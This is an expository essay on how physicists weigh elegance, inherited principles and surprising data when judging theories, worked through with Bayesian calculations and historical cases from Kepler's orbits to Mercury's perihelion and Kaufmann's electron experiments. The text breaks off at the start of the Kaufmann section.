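# Elegance, inherited frameworks and surprising data in the assessment of physical theories

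## What theories are judged on besides data

Physicists judge a theory first by whether it agrees with experiment and observation. They also consider whether it is simple, whether it fits the laws they already accept, and whether anyone has found a rival to it. These are *nonempirical considerations*, reasons for or against a theory other than its fit with data about the things it describes. They matter most where decisive data are missing, as they were for much of Johannes Kepler's work on planetary orbits around 1600 and are today for string theory, a proposed account of all the forces of nature that experiments cannot yet test. Relying on them has sometimes turned out well and sometimes badly, and physicists and philosophers still disagree about how much weight they deserve.

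### Why data leave the choice open

More than one theory can fit the same data, which philosophers call *underdetermination*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They can't have bought six oranges, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Similarly, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of measurements plotted on a graph, and each new point rules out infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many others.

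More data often settle the choice between theories, but occasionally no data could. Isaac Newton realised that his mechanics gives the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so no measurement made inside it could tell the two apart.

Philosophers disagree about how far this threatens real science. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, argues that the general thesis is mostly speculation resting on an "impoverished account of induction". Smeenk (2018), in *Gaining Access to the Early Universe*, says that philosophers tend to treat rival theories as plentiful, while physicists stress how hard it is to find even one that fits the evidence. Both can be right, because a rival can be made to fit the evidence without being well supported by it. Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, gives the example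 of the claim that NASA faked the moon landing. A determined believer can make that story compatible with every photograph and rock sample, but the evidence still decisively favors the landing. The cosmologist P. J. E. Peebles (2024), in *The Physicists' Philosophy of Physics*, takes what is probably the usual working view, that physicists cannot rule out a better theory that nobody has thought of. They can only accumulate successful predictions of different kinds, each of which makes such a theory less likely.

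When a prediction fails, the data also leave open which belief is wrong. Suppose a lamp stays dark when someone flips the switch. The bulb may be dead, but the prediction that it would light also depended on the switch, the fuse and the power supply. The extra beliefs needed to draw a prediction from the idea under test are called *auxiliary assumptions*, and any of them may be wrong. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in *Physical Theory and Experiment* in the early twentieth century, and it is now called Duhem's problem. Someone fixing a lamp can replace its parts one at a time, but Duhem thought physicists can't test their assumptions separately, because they need theory even to read their instruments. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to guess where an illness lies from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take the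 watch apart.

One of Pierre Duhem's examples concerns polarized light, in which the vibrations keep to a single direction. Franz Neumann had assumed that they run parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, two crossing beams should produce a pattern of light and dark bands. He saw no such bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But to make his prediction, Wiener had also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that a physicist could keep Neumann's idea by measuring brightness by potential energy instead. The experiment had shown that at least one of the assumptions was wrong, but not which one.

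Duhem argued that "good sense", rather than logic alone, ended the dispute over whether light consists of projectiles or waves. Newton's projectile theory implied that light moves faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. When Léon Foucault found that light moves more slowly in water, many physicists concluded that light consists of waves in an ether, a medium supposed to fill space. Duhem objected that a determined physicist could have rebuilt the projectile theory to fit the result. He also objected that refuting projectiles would not prove the ether theory, since there might be a third possibility, and James Clerk Maxwell had since supplied one by treating light as an electrical disturbance. Duhem's example of good sense was Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had defended projectiles for years with one correction after another but gave up after Foucault's experiment, although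 logic did not oblige him to.

The philosopher Larry Laudan later complained that people draw far too much from arguments like Duhem's. Even if someone *could* save any hypothesis from any result, it would not follow that doing so is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy partly defends the other side, on the grounds that standards of reasonableness are themselves beliefs that people have revised before and might revise again, so appealing to them does not settle the argument. Laudan's distinction is still useful, because logic and data permit many more theories than any physicist would take seriously, and physicists rule out many of these on nonempirical grounds.

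### Three kinds of consideration

Some considerations are features of the theory itself. Philosophers call a feature that counts in a theory's favour a *theoretical virtue*, and they have been listing such virtues for decades. A well-known list by Thomas Kuhn has five, and *Systematizing the theoretical virtues* (Keas 2017) lists twelve, in four classes.

| Class | Virtue | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
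| Evidential | Evidential accuracy | The theory fits the observations |
| | Causal adequacy | It names causes that could plausibly produce the effects |
| | Explanatory depth | It traces causes further back, or covers more "what if things had been different" cases |
| Coherential | Internal consistency | It contains no contradiction |
| | Internal coherence | Its parts belong together, without patches for single problems |
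| | Universal coherence | It sits well with other well-supported beliefs |
| Aesthetic | Beauty | It gives aesthetic pleasure to people who understand it |
| | Simplicity | It explains the same facts as its rivals with less theoretical content |
| | Unification | It explains more kinds of fact with the same theoretical content |
| Diachronic (visible only over time) | Durability | It has survived tests |
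| | Fruitfulness | It has led to further discoveries |
| | Applicability | It has guided practical action, as in technology |

Two of these criteria are at least partly empirical, since evidential accuracy is fit with data and durability is largely fit with data that arrived later. The others differ from one another more than their names suggest. Galileo's law of free fall works near the surface of the Earth. Newton's account has explanatory depth because it also covers a fall from any height, or towards an Earth with a different mass. It has unification because the same laws cover many phenomena besides free fall. *Elegance*, the word physicists often use, does not match any one row. It usually means a felt beauty that combines economy, symmetry and unexpected connections.

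Keas ranks the aesthetic virtues below the evidential and coherential ones, which he considers the usual order. He allows that the aesthetic virtues may not be independent signs of a theory's truth. Ernan McMullin, whose earlier classification Keas builds on, left them out because he found them too problematic.

Universal coherence leads to another consideration, a theory's fit with the *inherited framework*, meaning the accepted theories, principles and wider beliefs against which physicists judge anything new. The framework can include specific laws. Critics of the steady state theory, in which new matter appears continually as the universe expands, objected that it broke the conservation of energy. The framework can also include principles more general than any one theory. Smeenk mentions the symmetry principles of modern physics, which state that the laws stay the same under some change,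 such as rotating the whole laboratory. Religious beliefs can also be part of the framework. Kepler treated beauty as a partial sign of truth because he believed that God had made nature to delight as well as to function.

The inherited framework also affects what physicists blame when a prediction fails. If a falling weight does not accelerate uniformly, they blame air resistance and leave mechanics alone. Duhem thought this sensible, since the alternative would be to give up a vast and successful theory because of one observation. He also warned against believing such principles forever. For thousands of years people held that light in a uniform medium travels in straight lines, and carpenters and surveyors used this principle to decide what counted as straight. Francesco Grimaldi then observed diffraction, the bending of light around edges. For a time physicists attributed the effect to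 some source of error, but optics advanced quickly once they gave up the principle.

Keas's table has no row for the remaining considerations, because they are facts about the research, not the theory. Physicists may have searched hard for a rival and found none, or the strategy that produced the theory may have produced successful theories before. The philosopher Richard Dawid included both in a formal account of how a theory could gain support without new data, along with the fact that a theory sometimes explains things nobody designed it to explain. These facts are, in a sense, observations of physicists at work. How much they show depends on how thorough the search was and how similar the earlier cases were. Smeenk thinks physicists could usually settle such questions in the historical cases, where they could apply the theory to accessible phenomena, but can't in the parts of fundamental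 physics now beyond the reach of experiment.

### Suggesting, pursuing and believing

Physicists use nonempirical considerations for three purposes, and a reason strong enough for one may be far too weak for another.

Taste is least controversial when it is used to suggest theories. Kepler tested several attractive closed curves against the positions of Mars before he settled on the ellipse, which is less simple than the circle. Choosing candidates by taste does little harm as long as physicists can use data to reject them.

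Physicists also judge whether a theory is worth working on. Laudan separated *pursuit*, deciding that a theory is worth developing, from *acceptance*, deciding to believe it, and *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) develops the distinction. As the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce emphasised, testing an idea takes time, energy and money, so physicists have to weigh these against what they might learn. A theory can be worth pursuing even if nobody believes it. Physicists study the Ising model, a drastically simplified picture of a magnet, knowing that it misrepresents real magnets. The search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, was worthwhile whether or not the particle existed, because excluding it would also have taught physicists a great deal.

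Loose analogies and hunches are acceptable guides when physicists decide which theories to pursue, and several incompatible theories can be worth pursuing at once. Smeenk notes that two physicists who think a theory equally likely to be true may still reasonably make different choices about pursuing it, because they differ in training or tolerance for risk. Physicists can have good reasons to work on a theory for decades and still have little reason to believe it, and Duerr and Fischer say explicitly that they do not regard promise as a form of confirmation.

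Most of the disputes are about whether criteria other than data justify believing a theory. Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote in 1980 that the beauty of general relativity was the real reason for believing it. This is a much stronger claim than saying its beauty made it worth studying. Tulodziecki describes a debate in which some philosophers hold that a theory with more virtues is more likely to be true, so virtues can break a tie between theories that fit the data equally well. Their opponents accept that physicists choose this way, but think they do so for convenience. Tulodziecki doubts that the general argument linking virtues to truth would settle much even if it succeeded, because in a serious scientific controversy one theory rarely has all the virtues.

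### Weighing prior judgment against a surprising result

Probability theory gives a way to state how much a nonempirical consideration counts for, and how much data it takes to outweigh it. Take two hypotheses, A and B, and a new result D. The *prior odds* are how much more probable A is than B before anyone counts D. Earlier data go into them, and so do simplicity, fit with accepted laws and everything else in the previous pages, to whatever extent these bear on truth. The *Bayes factor* is how many times more probable D is if A is true than if B is true. Bayes' rule then gives the odds after the result:

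**posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor**

or, writing P(A | D) for the probability of A given D,

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)].

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(A | D) equals P(D | A) × P(A) / P(D), and the same formula holds for B, so P(D) cancels when P(A | D) is divided by P(B | D).

Suppose physicists put the odds at 100 to 1 against a new theory because it is ugly and breaks an accepted principle. An experiment then gives a result that is 1,000 times more probable under the new theory than under the old one. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/100 by this Bayes factor of 1,000 gives posterior odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the new theory. If these are the only two possibilities, its probability has risen from about 1% to about 91%.

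In these terms, a result overrides the case against a theory when its Bayes factor exceeds the odds against the theory, which here means a factor above 100. A Bayes factor of 20 would have left the theory at 5 to 1 against. Philosophers would still call such a result *confirmation*, since they use the word for any rise in probability, whereas physicists often reserve it for very strong evidence. The theory's ugliness still counts even when it is overridden, because the final odds in the theory's favor would have been higher without it.

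The rule does not determine the prior odds, so people who agree on the data can still disagree about the theory. A physicist who starts at 10,000 to 1 against, and accepts the same Bayes factor of 1,000, ends at 10 to 1 against. Only someone who gives the theory a probability of exactly zero cannot be persuaded by any result, which is one way to read Duhem's warning about principles that seem certain. The rule also leaves underdetermination and Duhem's problem unsolved. The odds compare only A with B, and do not account for a theory C that nobody has proposed. If a faulty auxiliary assumption or an undetected error could have produced D, then D was less improbable under the old theory than it seemed, and the Bayes factor is smaller.

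Physicists usually report surprise in a different unit, *sigma*, which is the number of standard deviations between a result and its expected value. If a theory predicts 100 and the measurement gives 115 with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 5, the result is 3 sigma high. When errors follow the usual bell curve, chance alone produces a result at least 3 sigma high about once in 740 tries, and one at least 5 sigma high about once in 3.5 million. Counting deviations in both directions doubles these probabilities, to about 1 in 370 and 1 in 1.7 million.

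These figures give the probability of a result at least this extreme if the accepted theory is right, not the probability that the accepted theory is right, which also depends on the prior odds and on what the rival predicts. A rival gains most if it predicted exactly the value observed. In that case, if errors follow a bell curve, the Bayes factor in its favour is about 90 for a 3 sigma result and about 270,000 for a 5 sigma result. If the prior odds were 100 to 1 against the rival, the 3 sigma result would leave it slightly less probable than the accepted theory, while the 5 sigma result would make it about 2,700 times as probable. A rival compatible with almost any value gains much less from the same measurement, because it gave the observed value only a small probability.

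## Planetary orbits from Copernicus to Einstein, 1543 to 1915

Until Kepler, astronomers built their theories of the planets out of circles. They followed Aristotle, who held in the fourth century BC that heavenly bodies move at constant speed along circles or combinations of circles. *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (McAllister 1996) describes the grounds for this rule. In Aristotle's physics, forces can push earthly things out of their natural places, but the heavens are made of a fifth element, ether, whose only natural motion is uniform and circular. People also found the circle beautiful, and some argued that no other path could repeat evenly for ever. The stars appear to circle the sky at a constant rate every night, which gave the rule some observational support.

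The planets fit the rule of uniform circular motion badly. Mars, for example, appears to move 40 percent faster in one part of the zodiac than on the opposite side (Smith 2014, *Kepler's Astronomia Nova*). Around AD 150 Claudius Ptolemy got much better agreement with the *equant*, a point away from the centre of a planet's circle. Seen from the equant, the planet turns through equal angles in equal times, so its speed along the circle must vary, contrary to the rule. Ptolemy's theory dominated Western astronomy for 1,400 years because it was accurate, though natural philosophers complained about the equant for much of that time.

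### Copernicus's complaint

Nicolaus Copernicus set the Earth in motion around the Sun in *De revolutionibus* (1543), but his complaint against Ptolemy was about the equant. He admitted that Ptolemy's theories matched the observed positions. He objected that they never let a planet move uniformly about the centre of its own circle, and he replaced the equants with extra small circles that all turned uniformly. He gave up the inherited principle that the Earth rests at the centre of the universe while restoring the principle of uniform circular motion, which he cared about more.

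Some of Copernicus's readers shared his concern for uniform circular motion. Erasmus Reinhold, a leading astronomer at Wittenberg, wrote the axiom on the title page of his copy, and the moving Earth seems not to have troubled him much. Tycho Brahe, the Danish nobleman who ran the best observatory in Europe, never accepted that the Earth moves. Yet he wrote in 1587 that the equant was a far more absurd offence against astronomy than a moving Earth.

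The data gave astronomers little reason to switch from the Ptolemaic system to the Copernican one. Gingerich (2011) recounts in *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it* that Tycho looked for Mars in August 1593 and found it 4 degrees from where the Copernican tables put it. The Ptolemaic tables were wrong by 5 degrees in the other direction. The Copernican theory was not clearly simpler either. McAllister points out that nobody had to use all the Ptolemaic circles at once, though writers often say that Copernicus cut the number from about eighty to thirty. A Ptolemaic astronomer needed about six circles to find one planet, while a Copernican needed the circles for both that planet and the Earth.

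Copernicus claimed that his theory had harmony, and he compared Ptolemy's system to a body assembled from the limbs of different people. This was partly a matter of taste, but it also reflected two features of his arrangement. Planets nearer the Sun move faster, and the size of every orbit is fixed relative to the distance from the Earth to the Sun. In the terms of Keas's table, the theory had more internal coherence than Ptolemy's and about the same evidential accuracy.

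### Kepler's solids and the orbit of Mars

Kepler wanted to know why there were six planets and what set their spacing. In *Mysterium Cosmographicum* (1596) he answered both questions with the five regular solids, the only solid shapes whose faces are identical regular polygons meeting in the same way at every corner. Five solids fit into the gaps between six spheres. Each solid's corners touch the sphere outside it and its faces touch the sphere inside it, so geometry alone fixes the ratio of the two spheres' sizes. The order of the solids in the table comes from Columbia University Libraries' catalogue entry for the 1621 edition. The table compares the ratios given by the geometry with modern ratios, calculated by dividing the inner planet's greatest distance from the Sun by the outer planet's least distance.

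| Solid | Planets | Ratio from geometry | Modern ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | Saturn, Jupiter | 0.577 | 0.604 |
| Tetrahedron | Jupiter, Mars | 0.333 | 0.337 |
| Dodecahedron | Mars, Earth | 0.795 | 0.736 |
| Icosahedron | Earth, Venus | 0.795 | 0.741 |
| Octahedron | Venus, Mercury | 0.577 | 0.650 |

The agreement is close enough to explain the model's appeal, with a largest error of about 11 percent, but it has no physical significance. More accurate distances might have improved or ruined the match, and Kepler joined Tycho in Prague in 1600 partly to get them. Tycho died the next year, and Kepler worked on the orbit of Mars until 1605.

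Kepler began with a circle and an equant, though Copernicus had rejected the equant. Ptolemy had put the centre of the circle halfway between the equant and the Earth. Kepler measured from the Sun instead, and used observations to work out where the centre lay. He chose observations from when the Earth was passing between the Sun and Mars, because Mars then lies in the same direction from both. He fitted the model to four of them, after some seventy rounds of trial and error, and checked it against eight others. Smith gives the average discrepancy as about 50 arcseconds and the largest as 2 arcminutes 12 arcseconds. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute, and the full Moon is about 30 arcminutes wide.

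The model was nevertheless false. It gave the right directions from the Sun to Mars but the wrong distances, as Kepler could show by triangulation. The distances would be right only if the orbit's centre lay about halfway between the Sun and the equant, where Ptolemy's rule would have put it. When Kepler moved the centre there, the directions were wrong by as much as 8 arcminutes.

Kepler's misfit of eight arcminutes was about a quarter of the width of the Moon, and no earlier astronomer would have worried about it. *Kepler's "Vicarious Hypothesis"* (Kepler's Discovery) quotes Kepler's remark that Ptolemy claimed no better than 10 arcminutes for his own observations. Tycho's were usually accurate to 2 arcminutes. With these figures as standard deviations, the misfit was 0.8 sigma by Ptolemy's standard and 4 sigma by Tycho's. One such observation would have given a rival that predicted the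 right position a Bayes factor of about 1.4 by Ptolemy's standard and about 3,000 by Tycho's. Kepler thanked God for Tycho and wrote that the eight minutes had led the way to "the reformation of all of astronomy".

Kepler gave up the equant first, because he could not see how an empty point in space could govern a planet. He believed that a force from the rotating Sun drives the planets and weakens with distance, so a planet moves faster when it is nearer the Sun. As a convenient approximation, he used the rule that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, later called his second law. With this rule and a circular orbit, errors of about 8 arcminutes appeared again, midway between the ends and the sides of the orbit. He then tried a narrower, egg-shaped orbit, which he approximated by an ellipse to simplify the calculation. The errors were now almost the same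 size in the opposite direction, so the right orbit had to lie halfway between the two. That curve is itself an ellipse, narrower than the circle by only 429 parts in 100,000.

The data ruled out a circular orbit for Mars fairly conclusively, because the triangulated distances also showed that the orbit comes in at the sides, but they did not single out the ellipse. Gingerich says that other ovals would have fitted equally well, and Kepler's correspondent David Fabricius achieved the same fit with a set of circles. Kepler replied that Fabricius's model was a daughter of "mother geometry", and that he preferred the daughters of "mother physics". He settled on the ellipse once he noticed that the Sun lies at one focus, which let him imagine a magnetic force moving the planet in and out. He was wrong about the magnetic force, but his demand for a physical cause was more useful than the old demand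 for circles. It had also led him to correct the Earth's orbit, which removed far more of the error in the predicted positions of Mars than the ellipse did. Gingerich estimates that this correction reduced the error from nearly 5 degrees to about half a degree.

Kepler was also lucky. *Lambert's problem in orbital dynamics* (2025) repeats the argument that Tycho's measurements were precise enough to rule out a circular orbit but too coarse to show the small pulls of the other planets. If the data had been precise enough to show those pulls, Kepler might not have found the ellipse.

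Copernicus had rejected the equant as ugly, but it was a good approximation to the truth. A planet obeying Kepler's laws moves almost uniformly as seen from the focus of its ellipse that the Sun does not occupy. If e is the eccentricity, a measure of how far the Sun lies off centre, Ptolemy's arrangement differs from Kepler's in direction by at most about e²/4 radians. Kepler's value of e for Mars was 0.0926, which gives 7.4 arcminutes, nearly all of the misfit he found.

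Kepler gave up circular orbits but kept his model of the planets' spacing, which was based on the five regular solids. He reissued *Mysterium Cosmographicum* in 1621 and, according to ThatsMaths' *Kepler's Magnificent Mysterium Cosmographicum* (2016), never abandoned the model. *What Naturalness Measures* (Profumo, 2026) treats it as an early case of trusting beauty more than there were grounds to. The same taste for mathematical harmony led Kepler to his third law, published in 1619, which states that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. He was as attached to the false regularity as to the true one, so he could not tell them apart by their appeal. The solids were also meant to explain why there were exactly six planets, but William Herschel discovered a seventh, Uranus, in 1781, and there is no sixth regular solid.

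### How astronomers received the ellipse

Kepler published the ellipse in *Astronomia nova* in 1609, and McAllister argues that aesthetic objections slowed its acceptance. Astronomers of the time saw the ellipse as a distorted circle. Fabricius had told Kepler in 1607 that abolishing circular and uniform motion seemed more absurd the more he thought about it, and had suggested keeping the circle and adding a small extra one. The theory's accuracy was hard to judge at first, because few astronomers knew the mathematics of ellipses well enough to derive predictions from the theory.

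Astronomers became more willing to accept Kepler's elliptical orbits after 1627, when he published the *Rudolphine Tables*, from which anyone could calculate planetary positions and compare them with the sky. The tables worked well even for Mercury, which had given astronomers the most trouble. McAllister's best example is Peter Crüger, a professor of mathematics at Danzig. In 1624 Crüger rejected Kepler's hypotheses and hoped that God would provide some other theory of Mars. By 1629 he was using the tables, had gone back to a book of Kepler's that he had often thrown aside, and wrote that he was "no longer repelled by the elliptical form of the planetary orbits". Galileo never accepted the ellipse. His *Dialogue* of 1632 offered readers a choice between Ptolemy and Copernicus and left the ellipse out, although he knew Kepler's work.

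McAllister concludes that the ellipse, unlike Copernicus's system, was a true revolution, because astronomers had to set aside their sense of beauty to accept it. This fits his wider theory that scientists learn to find beautiful whatever has worked before. The letters support his account of the resistance and what overcame it, at least for Crüger. They are weaker evidence that the ellipse itself accounted for the tables' success, because the tables also contained the corrected orbit of the Earth and the area rule. Smith suspects that hardly anyone worked through *Astronomia nova* closely enough to see how little the ellipse contributed for Mars. Astronomers accepted the ellipse long before they accepted the area rule, even though Kepler's argument for the ellipse depended on that rule.

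### Neptune, Vulcan and dust

In 1687 Isaac Newton derived Kepler's laws from a force of gravity that weakens as the square of the distance. Because the planets also attract one another, their orbits depart slightly from perfect ellipses, and astronomers learned to calculate these departures accurately. By the nineteenth century Newton's law had taken the place that circular motion once held in the inherited framework, with much better evidence behind it. Astronomers then found that two planets did not follow their calculated paths. They call such a conflict with accepted theory an *anomaly*.

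In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each assumed that the theory was right and that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and calculated where that planet would have to be. In September 1846, Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory looked where Le Verrier had suggested and found Neptune within a degree of that position.

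Mercury's orbit is an ellipse whose long axis slowly turns, so that the perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, moves forward. The pull of the known planets accounts for most of this motion. In 1859 Le Verrier found an unexplained remainder of about 38 arcseconds a century, and in 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb raised the figure to about 43. This remainder takes more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree, but the observations were good enough to show that it was real.

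Le Verrier proposed the same remedy as before, one or more unseen bodies, this time inside Mercury's orbit. Astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan and several reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm a sighting. By 1895 Newcomb thought that a planet heavy enough to do the job could not have escaped notice for so long. Others looked elsewhere, and Erwin Freundlich surveyed their attempts in 1915. John Norton goes through the survey in *The Material Theory of Induction*:

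- A flattened Sun would turn Mercury's orbit, but the flattening would have to be greater than observations of the Sun allowed.
- Asaph Hall suggested in 1894 that gravity weakens slightly faster than the square of the distance, with an exponent of 2.0000001574 in place of 2. This turns the ellipse by about 0.10 arcseconds per orbit, and Mercury completes 415 orbits a century, so the total comes out close to the observed value. But a change of this size would also disturb the Moon, whose motion agreed with Newton's law.
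- Hugo von Seeliger appealed to the dust that causes the zodiacal light, a faint glow around the Sun. Dust inside Mercury's orbit would push the perihelion forward and dust outside would hold it back, so the result depended on how the dust was distributed. Freundlich argued that other evidence limited it to far less matter than Seeliger needed.

In November 1915 Albert Einstein calculated Mercury's orbit from his new theory of gravity, general relativity. The theory adds to each orbit a turn, in radians, of

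**6πGM / [a(1 − e²)c²]**

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a half the long axis of the orbit and e its eccentricity. For Mercury this is 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 a century. Einstein had no quantity left to adjust, since astronomers and physicists had already measured every symbol in the formula for other reasons.

Le Verrier had good reasons to propose an unseen body for both Uranus and Mercury. Newton's law had succeeded with nearly everything in the solar system, and astronomers had found several new bodies there since 1781, so an unseen body was a more probable cause of trouble than a flaw in the law. The idea was also worth pursuing because it told observers where to look. After 1846 the case for trying it was, if anything, stronger, because it had just worked for Uranus. The two cases differed in the result of the search, which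 Le Verrier could not have known in advance. Norton calls an assumption of this kind an evidential debt, meaning something a theory needs but has no independent evidence for yet. Galle supplied that evidence for Uranus within weeks by finding the predicted planet, but nobody ever found the body proposed to explain Mercury's orbit.

Astronomers also had good reason to keep Newton's law when they failed to find Vulcan. They had no better theory, and they could infer very little about what one would look like from a discrepancy of 43 arcseconds a century. The anomaly stood for 56 years before Einstein explained it.

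Norton uses Vulcan to ask how much the elegance of general relativity contributed to this success. If nineteenth-century observers had found the planet where Mercury's motion required it, Newton's theory would have accounted for the whole advance. Einstein's theory, despite its elegance, would have predicted 43 arcseconds too much.

### The penalty for adjustable theories

Hall's exponent and Seeliger's dust could both reproduce the advance of Mercury's perihelion, but Einstein's 43 arcseconds impressed people more. Physicists at the time stressed that he had used no arbitrary constants. Probability theory quantifies this preference with a number usually called the *Occam factor*, after William of Ockham, the medieval philosopher credited with the advice to prefer simple explanations.

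Bayesian Spectacles' *Ockham's Razor with Polyhedral Dice* describes someone who rolls a die with either 6 or 60 sides and gets a 5. The probability of a 5 is 1/6 with the first die and 1/60 with the second, so the roll favours the smaller die by a Bayes factor of 10. The larger die is less favoured because its probability was spread over many results that did not happen. A theory that can be adjusted to fit many possible observations has the same disadvantage.

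Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, apply this to Mercury, with figures that the astronomer Charles Lane Poor published in 1921 while arguing against relativity. Poor gave the unexplained advance as 41.6 arcseconds a century, with an error that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.0, and Einstein's prediction as 42.9. If Einstein is right and errors follow a bell curve, the probability density at 41.6 is

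P(41.6 | Einstein) = [1 / (2.0 × √(2π))] × exp[−(41.6 − 42.9)² / (2 × 2.0²)] = 0.199 × 0.810 = 0.161.

The rival is Newton's theory with some adjustable addition, such as a planet, dust or a new exponent. It does not say how large the extra advance should be, so Jefferys and Berger spread its probability over a range. They use a bell curve centred on 0, because small departures from a successful theory are more believable than large ones. They give it a standard deviation of 50, because an effect of 100 or so would have shown up in the orbits of Venus, the Earth and Mars. The measured value is the true advance plus an error. Independent variances add, so the rival's predictions for the measurement have a standard deviation of √(50² + 2²) = 50.04. Then

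P(41.6 | rival) = [1 / (50.04 × √(2π))] × exp[−41.6² / (2 × 50.04²)] = 0.00797 × 0.708 = 0.00564.

Dividing the first density by the second gives a Bayes factor of 28.6 in Einstein's favour.

With its extra quantity set to the best value, the rival would match 41.6 exactly and have a density of 0.199, against Einstein's 0.161, so it fits better by a factor of 1.24. But it did not predict that value. Averaging over all the values it allowed multiplies its density by (2.0 / 50.04) × 0.708, or about 1/35. This is the Occam factor, the penalty for flexibility. Its main part is the width the data allow divided by the width the theory allowed beforehand. Nuclear TALENT's *Bayesian model selection* presents it the same way.

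The width of 50 looks arbitrary, so Jefferys and Berger tried every other width. The best width for the rival is about 41.6, and even then the factor is 27.8. A narrower curve puts too little probability as far out as 41.6, and a wider one spreads it too thinly. The next table shows the factor for several widths, and for a rival curve centred on the observed value.

| Standard deviation of the rival's curve | Bayes factor for Einstein, curve centred on 0 | Bayes factor for Einstein, curve centred on 41.6 |
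|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17,000 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 69 | 8.1 |
| 41.6 | 27.8 | 16.9 |
| 50 | 28.6 | 20.3 |
| 100 | 44 | 40 |

The shape of the curve matters more than its width. Jefferys and Berger show that for any shape symmetric about 0 and falling away on both sides, the factor in Einstein's favor is at least about 15. Symmetry is an assumption that suits a changed law of gravity better than it suits Vulcan, since a planet inside Mercury's orbit could only push the perihelion forward. Folding the negative half of the bell curve onto the positive half doubles the rival's density there and cuts the factor from 28.6 to about 14. Even a factor of 28.6 would leave someone who began at 100 to 1 against Einstein at about 3.5 to 1 against.

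The right-hand column shows that the advantage disappears only if the curve is narrow as well as centred on the known answer. A centred curve with a width of 50 still leaves a factor of 20. At a standard deviation of about 1.5 the two theories are level, and a rival that predicts exactly 41.6 is ahead by the factor of 1.24. Someone in 1915 could easily have built this rival by claiming that gravity's exponent had always been Hall's value, to all ten decimal places.

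Most people would call it cheating to choose the exponent in Hall's law to fit Mercury's orbit, and the prior odds explain why. Hall's law with that exact exponent is one of a great many versions of the law, and before anyone looked at Mercury nothing favoured it over the others. Its prior probability is therefore only a small share of the whole family's. Unless there is some independent reason for the number, its low prior odds cancel out what it gains in the Bayes factor.

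Profumo objects that the Occam factor depends on a prior range that nothing justifies. The objection is mathematically correct, since the penalty is only as good as the range used to calculate it. It has less force for Mercury than it might elsewhere, because the other planets limited how large the effect could be and the result hardly changes for prior widths between 40 and 60. Jefferys and Berger still have to judge, before looking at the result, that a departure from Newton was more likely to be small than to be near 42, though Newton's record supports that judgment.

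An unseen planet is adjustable too, so Neptune should have paid the same penalty. Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, shows why it could afford to. Uranus gave astronomers a long series of errors with a pattern, where Mercury gave them in effect one number. Suppose the planet's position is settled and only the strength of its pull is unknown. The Bayes factor for the planet, against the view that the errors are random, is then

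**B = (1 + λ)^(−1/2) × exp[½ × λ/(1 + λ) × z²]**

Here z is the number of sigma by which the errors match the pattern the planet would cause, and λ measures how wide a range of predictions the theory allowed compared with what the data can resolve. The first term is the penalty and the second is the reward for matching. If the penalty is 1/25, a match of 2 sigma gives a factor of 0.3, which counts against the planet. A match of 3 sigma gives 3.6, and one of 10 sigma gives about 2 × 10²⁰. Costa considers the match for Uranus strong enough to have made Neptune virtually certain before anyone saw it, but does not calculate a value from the observations. The comparison is also only with random error, so it does not show that a planet was more probable than a change in the law of gravity, which was the choice facing astronomers who doubted Newton.

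For Vulcan, Costa also includes the failed searches. Without them, given a standard deviation of 20 for Vulcan's effect and an observed advance of 43 ± 0.5, the evidence favours general relativity over Vulcan by a factor of about 400. Costa then treats the searches as a measurement of Vulcan's effect, with the result 0 ± 5. This makes an advance of 43 almost impossible under the Vulcan hypothesis, and the factor rises above 10¹⁷. The figure of 5 is an assumption, and replacing it with 15 lowers the factor to about 15,000. Either factor would overcome most people's prior odds, but only in the comparison with Vulcan. The searches were much weaker evidence against Seeliger's dust, which nobody expected to see as a planet, and some astronomers still defended matter around the Sun in 1921.

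## Relativity before it was well tested, 1905 to 1970

Einstein published the special theory of relativity in 1905, ten years before he explained Mercury's orbit, and the first experiment to test it went against it. The theory starts from the principles that the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at constant velocity and that light travels at the same speed, c, however its source moves. It follows that a body gets harder to accelerate as its speed approaches c. Physicists of the time called this an increase in mass and looked for it in the electrons that radium emits, some of which travel at more than 90 percent of c.

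### Kaufmann's fast electrons

The German physicist Walter Kaufmann began these measurements in 1901, before relativity existed. *Hazy spots on photographic plates* describes his method. A grain of radium in an evacuated vessel sent a narrow beam of electrons towards a photographic plate. On the way, an electric field pushed the electrons in one direction and a magnetic field pushed them at right angles to it. The fields deflected slow electrons further than fast ones, so the mixture of speeds left a curve on the plate instead of a spot. Kaufmann used the position of each point on the curve to calculate the electrons' speed and the ratio of their charge to their mass. Physicists assumed that the charge stays the same at all speeds, so they took a falling ratio to mean a rising mass. For his last series, published in 1906, he exposed five plates for 40 to 48 hours each and measured 49 points.

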